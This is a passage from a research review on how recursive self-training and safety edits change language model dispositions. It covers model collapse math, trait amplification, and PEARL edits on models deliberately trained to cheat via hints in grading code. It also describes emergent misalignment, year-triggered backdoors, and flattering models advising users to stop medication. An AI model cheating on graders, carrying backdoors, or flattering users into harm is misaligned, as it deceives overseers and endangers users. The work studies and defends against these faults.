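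A developer who relies on self-generated replay usually has no original data to keep. The nearest substitute is to save the first frozen copy's outputs and reuse them in every round. By the reasoning above, this should keep later models close to the first copy, including its unwanted disposition. Generating replay from a new copy each round would let the disposition drift, along with the rest of the model's behavior.

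### A behaviour shown in 1% of outputs

Suppose a model shows an unwanted behaviour in 1% of its outputs, and a developer trains the next model on 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 shows the behaviour is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If every generation copies the frequencies it sees, and Xₖ is the number of unwanted outputs in sample k, then

Xₖ₊₁ ~ Binomial(100, Xₖ/100).

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analyse this process in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. The expected rate of the behaviour stays at 1% however many rounds there are, because each round leaves it unchanged on average. But the rate in each lineage of models drifts until the behaviour appears in none of the outputs or all of them, after which the rate can't change. For the average to remain at 1%, 99 in 100 lineages must lose the behaviour and 1 in 100 must end up always showing it.

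They also show how fast this happens. For a rare behaviour, the chance that it survives k rounds is approximately

1 − exp(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ),

and λ is the expected number of unwanted outputs in the first sample, here 1. After ten rounds, about 84% of lineages have lost the behaviour. In the other 16%, its average rate has risen to about 6%. A developer who ran one lineage and hoped for collapse would therefore have a good chance of removing the behaviour and a smaller chance of making it several times more common.

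With a more realistic sample of 10,000 outputs, λ is 100. The chance of losing the behaviour within ten rounds is then about 3 in 100 million, and half the lineages would still have it after nearly 300 rounds.

A common disposition is even less likely to be lost. If the model flatters users in 40% of its outputs, the chance that a sample of 100 contains no flattery is less than 1 in 10²¹. Random drift would eventually remove flattery from 60% of lineages and make it universal in the other 40%. By Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, the expected time until all outputs are the same is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution, so the process takes about 12 times as long for a behaviour that starts at 40% as for one that starts at 1%.

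The calculation assumes fair and independent sampling, exact copying, and no edit data or older data in the mixture. It also assumes the behaviour is equally likely on every prompt. If the behaviour instead appears every time on 1% of prompts and the developer reuses the same prompts, resampling the answers will never remove it.

Exact copying is the least realistic assumption. A model retrained from its predecessor's weights can already produce the behaviour, and 100 examples without it may hardly lower its probability, so a behaviour missing from one sample can return in the next. When collapse does remove rare outputs, knowledge of an obscure subject or a rarely needed refusal is as likely to disappear as an equally rare fault.

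Sampling settings can make a behaviour's frequency move steadily in one direction instead of drifting randomly. With two possible answers, sampling at temperature T raises the odds of each to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, a behaviour that appears in 1% of outputs falls to about 0.01% in one round, while one that appears in 60% rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes the more general point that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

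### Seeded traits over many generations

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether dispositions grow or fade in real language models. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They used seven traits:

- flattery;
- harmful advice;
- hopelessness;
- contempt for humanity;
- superstitious optimism ("lucky");
- a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss");
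- pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait. This seeded model answered open-ended questions about work, health and other personal matters, and its answers became the training data for the next model. Each new model started from the original weights, without the trait, so it could pick up the trait only from the training text. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for the trait. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

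In most runs, the trait held steady or faded. The outcome depended heavily on the amount of data. When Qwen3-4B learned the lucky trait from 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40 answers, the trait grew. With 26 starting examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth round. Larger samples made the results more stable. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some runs with enough starting examples it lasted for 20 rounds.

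This agrees with the sampling calculation in one respect, which is that a trait can drift when samples are small but tends to persist when they are large. A developer's replay set usually has thousands of examples, so repeated copying would probably preserve a disposition rather than weaken it. The disposition should persist even more easily in a safety edit, because the model already has it.

Roe and colleagues also had base models write free-form documents instead of answers. They could test three of the traits this way, and these grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Harmful advice and bliss grew in Qwen3-32B with 30 documents per round, but held steady or faded with 50.

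To see whether amplification was repeatable, Roe and colleagues reran some of the question-and-answer experiments in which a trait had grown. With the same seeded model and new random seeds for the later rounds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, it grew in only 1 of 170. That last figure may understate how repeatable amplification is, because some of the retrained models probably never acquired the trait properly.

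When training amplified a trait, it usually also damaged the model's writing. Models with the most amplified luckiness answered mostly in emojis, and those with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues consider this a natural safeguard, since a developer would notice the damage. Flattery was a partial exception, because models that became more flattering fell into formulaic praise but stayed fluent enough to encourage users to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils.

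### Training that rewards the latest model

The traits grew much more reliably under *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(θ(y⁺)/θ₀(y⁺)) − log(θ(y⁻)/θ₀(y⁻))]),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model in training, θ₀ is the same model at the start of the round, and β controls how strongly the loss discourages departures from θ₀.

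Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. They carried the trained weights over from each round to the next. Replay has no effect on average while a model still matches its frozen copy, but from the first step their loss pushes the model away from the original's answers, and it keeps pushing in the same direction in every round.

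Under this training, bliss and the lucky trait grew strongly in Qwen3-4B across a wide range of settings. Contempt for humanity grew moderately and harmful advice only slightly. The models mostly stayed coherent, though their sentences became shorter. When Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the original weights, the growth largely stopped. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

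Other kinds of training can be stable without restarts. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without restarting it, no trait grew significantly. The preference for newer answers seems to contribute more to trait growth than the repetition does. OpenAI's goblins fit this pattern, because a reward had favoured them before any outputs were reused. The loss of refusals in recursive self-distillation also fits, because a cue was present in every round.

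Roe and colleagues warn that user feedback could have the same effect on flattery if people consistently prefer agreeable answers. A developer could then remove flattery in one edit and strengthen it again through routine preference training, even if the replay did not contribute.

Their datasets were small, and they trained with LoRA on models from only two families. The 15-point threshold would also miss a trait that grew slowly.

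### Gender bias that grows before collapse

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied a bias that a model had learned from ordinary data. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions, then on five successive rounds of biographies that the models wrote. In one version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the other, it wrote whole biographies when given three real ones.

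To measure bias, they had each model choose between a person's actual profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women in the same profession. The bias score in the table combines these gaps across professions, and a higher score means more bias. After the training on real biographies, the model had a bias score of 13.18 and an accuracy of 42.14% on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

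| Starting weights for each round | Source of biographies | Bias after one round | Bias after five rounds | MMLU after five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round's model | Real openings | 15.84 | 19.38 | 32.08 |
| Previous round's model | Three examples | 16.36 | 13.45 | 24.63 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Real openings | 17.51 | 17.92 | 39.14 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Three examples | 16.39 | 18.90 | 37.31 |

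Bias increased in the first round in all four versions, when MMLU scores had fallen by less than two points. The increase tended to follow existing associations, such as nursing with women and professorships with men. Bias rose even in the version that kept the real opening of each biography, which made up nearly half of the text.

The second row may show collapse removing a bias. The score peaked at 18.82 after two rounds, then returned almost to its starting point. By then, the model's general knowledge score was no better than guessing.

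Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the first version as bias grew. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the text became more predictable. The MMLU score, which fell by ten points over the same rounds, is better evidence of lost ability. The bias scores also rose and fell between rounds, so small differences between the versions may not be meaningful.

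They sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which may explain part of the increase. In the two-answer calculation, five rounds at that temperature would raise a 60% association to about two thirds. Roe and colleagues cite another experiment in which a political bias also increased as GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own political documents. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which tracks toxic and repetitive text, derives an upper limit on amplification and proposes a way to reduce amplification under beam search.

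### When a model cuts off its own rare answers

A 2026 student project tried to use repeated self-distillation to remove *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data. The students trained a small LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice. Then, in each of ten rounds, they had the model answer 1,024 medical prompts and trained it on its own answers, without filtering them or using a reward.

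They sampled from a modified version of the model's distribution. At each position, they allowed only the model's 20 most likely tokens, and only the smallest group of those that together held 80% of the probability. This removes unlikely tokens from the training text, so training on it makes them even less likely. They also used a high temperature of 1.6, which made the probabilities of the remaining tokens more even.

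The rate of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%, a relative reduction of 23%. The students measured both rates with the adapter's effect multiplied by five, to bring out misalignment otherwise hard to see. Random changes of the same size to the adapter had almost no effect. But each rate comes from 400 answers to eight questions, so misaligned answers fell only from 70 to 54, which chance could explain. The project also used one model, one training run per condition and one AI judge.

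Two further tests suggest that the severity of a fault might matter. The students merged the adapter into the model at normal strength and at five times normal strength, then trained a new adapter on each model's own answers. Misalignment fell from 10.2% to 5.8% in the normal-strength model. It rose from 15.2% to 19.0% in the five-times-strength model, but that increase is small enough to be chance.

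The students' explanation is that truncation removes misaligned tokens only while they are unlikely. They asked both models to choose historical figures for a dinner party and measured the probabilities of the first name. The dictators' names they tracked had a combined probability of 0.23% in the milder model and 1.58% in the more severe one, while the harmless names had 35.5% and 12.2%. More of the dictators' names could therefore remain after truncation in the severe model and enter the training text.

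If this explanation is right, truncated replay could weaken a fault that the model rarely shows and preserve or strengthen one that it shows often. A run with fair sampling would show whether truncation was responsible, but the project didn't include one. A developer would also need to check what else the model lost, since truncation removes rare tokens from good answers too.

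## Whether a removed behaviour returns under later training

Developers usually keep training a model after a safety edit, to teach it new skills or adapt it to a customer's work. A fault that the edit seemed to remove may then return, much as models quickly relearned Korean after unlearning it. He and colleagues tested how well several editing methods withstand later training. None of their edits used replay, but one method, PEARL, trains a model to recover from its own bad answers. It therefore uses the faulty model's outputs in the correction without training the model to imitate them.

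### Two faulty models

He and colleagues worked with *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can study its removal. For the first fault, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Of the 2,000 training questions, 80% began with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The hint was a piece of grading code, a metadata field, a system note or a claim that some expert favoured that option. The training answers contained ordinary reasoning interrupted by a few sentences about following the hint, and ended with the hinted option.

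The second fault was emergent misalignment. After GPT-OSS-20B trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned.

Each edit faced three tests:

- Immediate removal: how often does the model misbehave straight after the edit?
- Durability: how often does it misbehave after training on the data that first caused the fault, or on 6,000 unrelated mathematics and programming examples?
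- Retained ability: how accurately does it answer multiple-choice questions without hints?

The edit data for cheating were 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with correct reasoning written by GPT-5. The broader fault had no trigger to target, so He and colleagues used 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Removing the cheating

Besides supervised fine-tuning on the edit data, He and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which makes the cheating answers less likely while training the model to keep answering questions without hints. They also used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. The reward was +1 for the correct option and −1 for the hinted option.

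The table gives percentages for each edited model, averaged over three runs. The cheating rate is the percentage of questions on which adding the hint makes a model switch to the hinted option, out of those it answers correctly without the hint.

| Model | GPT-OSS-20B, correct without hint | GPT-OSS-20B, cheating | Qwen3-4B, correct without hint | Qwen3-4B, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 | 26.1 | 53.8 | 19.8 |
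| Trained to cheat | 45.5 | 70.3 | 46.8 | 71.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.2 | 5.9 | 47.4 | 3.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | 56.1 | 6.6 | 25.1 | 74.8 |
| GRPO after brief fine-tuning | 56.0 | 7.2 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 | 2.0 | 49.7 | 1.6 |

The successful edits left the models less easily misled by hints than the originals. Gradient ascent seems to have worked best on Qwen3-4B. That model stopped choosing the hinted option, but it answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly.

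Plain GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving cheating at 74.8% and lowering accuracy to 25.1%. GRPO can learn only when the answers in a group earn different rewards. If a model chooses the hinted option 95% of the time, all four answers in a group will be the hinted option 81% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Brief fine-tuning on the edit data gave the model some good answers to reinforce, which fixed the cheating but did not restore all of the lost accuracy.

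### Starting from the model's own bad answers

An edit that is going well creates the opposite problem. Once the model cheats on only 2% of hinted questions, about 92% of groups of four contain no cheating, so GRPO again has little to learn from. It rarely sees the model begin to cheat and so gives it little practice at stopping. PEARL, short for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, supplies those beginnings:

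1. Before the edit, sample 50 answers to each prompt from the faulty model and keep those that show the fault.
2. If necessary, fine-tune the model briefly on the edit data.
3. Cut the bad answers off at random points, and use the fragments as openings for new answers.
4. Have the model write several answers from scratch and several continuations of each opening.
5. Reward each continuation on its own merits, compare it only with others from the same starting point, and update the model on the tokens it has just written.

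Because the loss leaves out the bad openings, the model never trains to reproduce them, as it would in replay.

He et al. also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same bad openings, each followed by a fixed corrective sentence and a good answer. On GPT-OSS-20B, this left cheating at 8.4%, compared with 2.0% for PEARL. The bad openings alone therefore don't explain PEARL's advantage. Letting the model work out its own recovery, and rewarding it when it succeeds, also seems to matter.

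The comparison with GRPO isn't perfectly controlled. PEARL sampled up to three times as many answers per prompt. It also ignored wrong answers that didn't follow the hint, while GRPO gave them a reward of −0.2, compared with −1 for cheating.

### Training the behaviour back in

He and colleagues then retrained the edited GPT-OSS-20B models on the original cheating examples. After 2,000 examples, cheating had risen to 35.5% in the model edited with supervised fine-tuning, 36.3% with GRPO and 21.8% with PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, the removed behaviour was at about 7.5% after 500 examples with both supervised fine-tuning and PEARL, but the supervised fine-tuning edit held up better after 2,000. He and colleagues suggest that this was because its edit data targeted the hints directly. PEARL's advantage therefore depends on the model and the fault.

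PEARL did much better with emergent misalignment. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B as it trained on more insecure code. GRPO and PEARL were both applied after brief fine-tuning on the safety answers. The first row shows the original model, which started with neither the misalignment nor an edit.

| Model | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
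|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.45 | 13.31 | 19.11 | 26.52 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83 | 7.21 | 10.48 | 14.82 |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.28 | 9.41 | 10.68 | 14.09 |
| GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 5.52 | 6.28 |
| PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.67 |

Even the model edited by supervised fine-tuning resisted insecure code better than the original model, which had never been misaligned. But a model edited to unlearn Korean relearned it much faster than a model that had never known it. The edit data may explain the difference, since safety answers teach a model something that protects it, while unlearning Korean only removes knowledge.

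Brief fine-tuning made GRPO worse here. Without it, GRPO's misalignment rate was 0.25% after the edit and 3.22% after training on 18,000 examples of insecure code. When GRPO sampled as many answers as PEARL, its final rate was 1.50%, compared with 0.12% for PEARL, so more sampling explains only part of PEARL's advantage in the table.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and scored these answers, so PEARL might have learned to produce answers that only GPT-4o-mini scores highly. However, three other models scored the same kind of answers and rated at most 0.5% as misaligned after 18,000 training examples, compared with 13% to 17% for supervised fine-tuning. None of the eight test questions was about code, which is a concern because other researchers found in 2026 that models that no longer show emergent misalignment on ordinary questions can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original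 bad data.

### Later training that had nothing to do with the fault

Most developers won't retrain a model on the data that caused its fault, so the unrelated mathematics and programming examples are a more realistic test. Training GPT-OSS-20B on them raised cheating from 5.9% to 11.1% after supervised fine-tuning, from 6.6% to 12.4% after GRPO and from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL. A removed behaviour can partly return even when nothing in the new data encourages it. Emergent misalignment did not return in this test.

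Unrelated training can also remove a fault. After such training, the Qwen3-4B model that GRPO had failed to correct cheated on 5.2% of questions, down from 74.8%, and its accuracy without hints doubled to 50.8%. Replaying the cheating model's own answers would probably have helped much less.

*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier draft of the work by He, Jiang and colleagues, tested whether removing one fault affects another, in this case a backdoor triggered by the year, like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. Supervised fine-tuning against cheating cut cheating to 0.8% but left the backdoor active 86.0% of the time. GRPO and PEARL, also aimed only at cheating, reduced the backdoor rate to 41.5% and 46.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%. With LoRA, the rate stayed near 90% under both methods.

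Replay that covered the backdoor, or matched the faulty model's probabilities closely enough to preserve it, would tend to prevent this accidental repair.

### When the reference model has the fault

PEARL's published loss includes a term that can act like replay. Let s be the opening, y the continuation, θ the model in training, θ_old the version that wrote y, and A the amount by which y's reward beat its group's average, scaled by the group's spread. The loss is

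L = −E[(θ(y|x, s)/θ_old(y|x, s)) · A] + β · KL(θ‖π_ref).

The last term penalises departures from a reference model, π_ref, which is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, either the faulty model or the faulty model after brief fine-tuning. In the cheating experiments, He and colleagues set β, the penalty's weight, to zero, so the penalty had no effect. They list no β for the emergent misalignment experiments and report no experiment that varied it. PEARL's success is therefore weak evidence on whether an edit can overcome a strong penalty for departing from a faulty model.

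A simple calculation shows why β matters. For a fixed reward r, the best a model can do under such a penalty is

θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose the reference model gives the unwanted answer 40% of the time, and the rewards are +1 and −1. With β at 1, the edited model would give the unwanted answer about 8% of the time. If the reference model gave it 99% of the time, the edited model would do so 93% of the time. With β at 0.1, the rate would be practically zero in both cases. This calculation leaves out GRPO's scaling of rewards and the limits of training, but it suggests that the penalty could preserve almost none of the unwanted behaviour or nearly all of it, depending on the penalty's strength and how common the behaviour is in the reference model.

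*Value Drifts* (2025), a study of political opinions, supports the idea that a reference model can hold a model's dispositions in place. It used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to favour or oppose immigration. The model's average stance moved by at most 0.02 in either case, which the paper attributes to the penalty. DPO, which measures progress relative to a reference model, strongly reinforced views the model already leaned towards but only partly reversed the others.

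### An earlier comparison of five algorithms

An earlier 2026 project tested DPO, PPO, GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation on models that always followed a planted hint. The hint was grading code, metadata or an invented authority's opinion. The table shows the drop in cheating in percentage points, as a range across the three kinds of hint.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
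|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.5–73.6 | 87.8–94.4 | 87.5–90.0 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0–57.2 | 0–0.5 |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75.4 | 0–1.5 |
| Self-distillation | 0.1–8.2 | 11.4–70.4 | Not tested |
| DPO | 0–3.7 | 0–2.5 | 1.0–68.0 |

Self-distillation barely changed Qwen3-4B and had mixed results on Llama. The project attributes these failures to a weak signal from the teacher, which makes sense if the teacher still tended to follow the hint, a problem like the one in the base-9 experiment. The project did not test a better teacher, so the results don't rule out self-distillation as a way to remove a fault.

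DPO's failure shows that a model can improve greatly on a faulty reference and still behave badly. Suppose the reference gives the wanted answer one time in a million. If training makes that answer a thousand times more likely, DPO's loss at a β of 1 falls from 0.69 to about 0.001. A developer watching only the loss would think the edit had worked, but the model would still give the unwanted answer 99.9% of the time.

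However, *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that DPO restored safety effectively across diverse prompts. A small experiment on flattery also suggests that the reference isn't the only factor. DPO with a flattering reference lowered the flattery score from 0.467 to 0.268, and a method with no reference lowered it to 0.176. But a third method that kept the flattering reference and changed the loss didn't follow DPO's pattern.

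The project concluded that supervised fine-tuning reliably erases a hidden objective and that later harmless training doesn't bring it back. He and colleagues later reported results that weaken both conclusions. In their experiments, GRPO worked on GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because their models cheated less consistently and so produced some good answers that could be rewarded. They also found that cheating removed by supervised fine-tuning could partly return. They didn't test DPO or self-distillation, so the project's results for those methods remain neither confirmed nor revised by their work.

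One behaviour returned sharply in the project itself. DPO had reduced metadata cheating in GPT-OSS-20B to 31.0%, its only large success. Further DPO, meant to improve the model's answers, raised cheating to 90.5%.

### Corrections written by the faulty model

Self-distillation has worked better when developers could search for a good version of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten faults, including flattery, deception and reward hacking, without using text from stronger models. Of the agents' 1,601 methods, 74% used the faulty model's own outputs. Of the methods for flattery, defined as giving in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers.

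For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' main score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed. In one comparison on flattery, adding a KL loss towards a frozen copy raised the result from 4.5% to 18.7%.

This is the closest published evidence on anchoring during a correction, and it suggests that a frozen copy of a faulty model can help remove the fault. The copy may have helped by protecting general abilities, which matters because Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged them. It may also have helped by supplying better answers, since a model that flatters a user who states an opinion can often answer the same question correctly when the user gives no opinion. In this second role, it resembles the teacher in UNMASK.

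Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer variations of a prompt similarly, can reinforce existing misaligned tendencies. They did not test whether their improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### A direct test of replay

The cheating model would suit a direct test because its answers are easy to check and its original version is available. Researchers could train it to cheat, make one edit, and then vary only the replay between runs.

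Researchers testing whether replay preserves a fault should create the fault by training all the weights rather than using LoRA. In a 2026 study of 15 backdoors, unrelated training removed backdoors more easily when researchers had installed them with LoRA. If almost any later training would remove the fault, an experiment would have little chance of showing that replay preserved it.

The edit could use 1,000 questions with only one kind of hint, such as grading code. In the earlier draft, He and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on any one kind reduced cheating below 5% on all four. That gives the researchers a clear spread of the correction to other prompts, which replay might block. They could then compare these kinds of replay:

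| Replay written by | Replay prompts | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating model | Questions with expert-opinion hints | Direct rehearsal of the fault |
| Cheating model | Questions without hints | Normal answers to similar questions |
| Cheating model | Ordinary chat | Answers on unrelated subjects |
| Original model | Each set of prompts above | Replay from a model not trained to cheat |

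Replay from the original model is an important control. If replay from the original and cheating models weakened the edit equally, the cause would be the extra training or a general pull towards old behaviour. If only the cheating model's replay weakened it, that would be good evidence that the replay preserved the fault. The original model also follows some hints, so researchers would need to remove the resulting answers from its replay or account for them.

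With the edit data fixed at 1,000 examples, adding 111, 1,000 or 9,000 replay examples would make replay 10%, 50% or 90% of the mixture. Each amount would need two runs, one training on sampled text and one on the frozen copy's full probabilities. The teacher's update rate and the direction of the KL divergence, which Zuin and colleagues varied separately, should stay fixed.

The researchers should measure cheating separately for grading code, expert opinions and the two kinds of hint that appear in neither the edit nor the replay. The last two matter most because the formula in the worked example doesn't cover them. The researchers should also record accuracy without hints and track which questions change.

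The test needs enough questions to detect a modest effect. He and colleagues used 200, and GPT-OSS-20B answered about 115 of them correctly without a hint. At a cheating rate of 6%, sampling error alone is about 2.2 percentage points. Using all 1,003 questions in their held-out set would reduce it to about 1 point, and several training runs per condition would show how much the result varies between runs.

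The researchers should give every edited model the same further training, in separate runs on unrelated reasoning and on small amounts of the original cheating data. Two models might both cheat on 2% of questions after the edit, but one might return to 30% after 500 cheating examples while the other needs 2,000. If the first had trained on the cheating model's replay and the second on the original model's, the cheating model's replay would have made cheating easier to restore, even though both models cheated equally often right after the edit.
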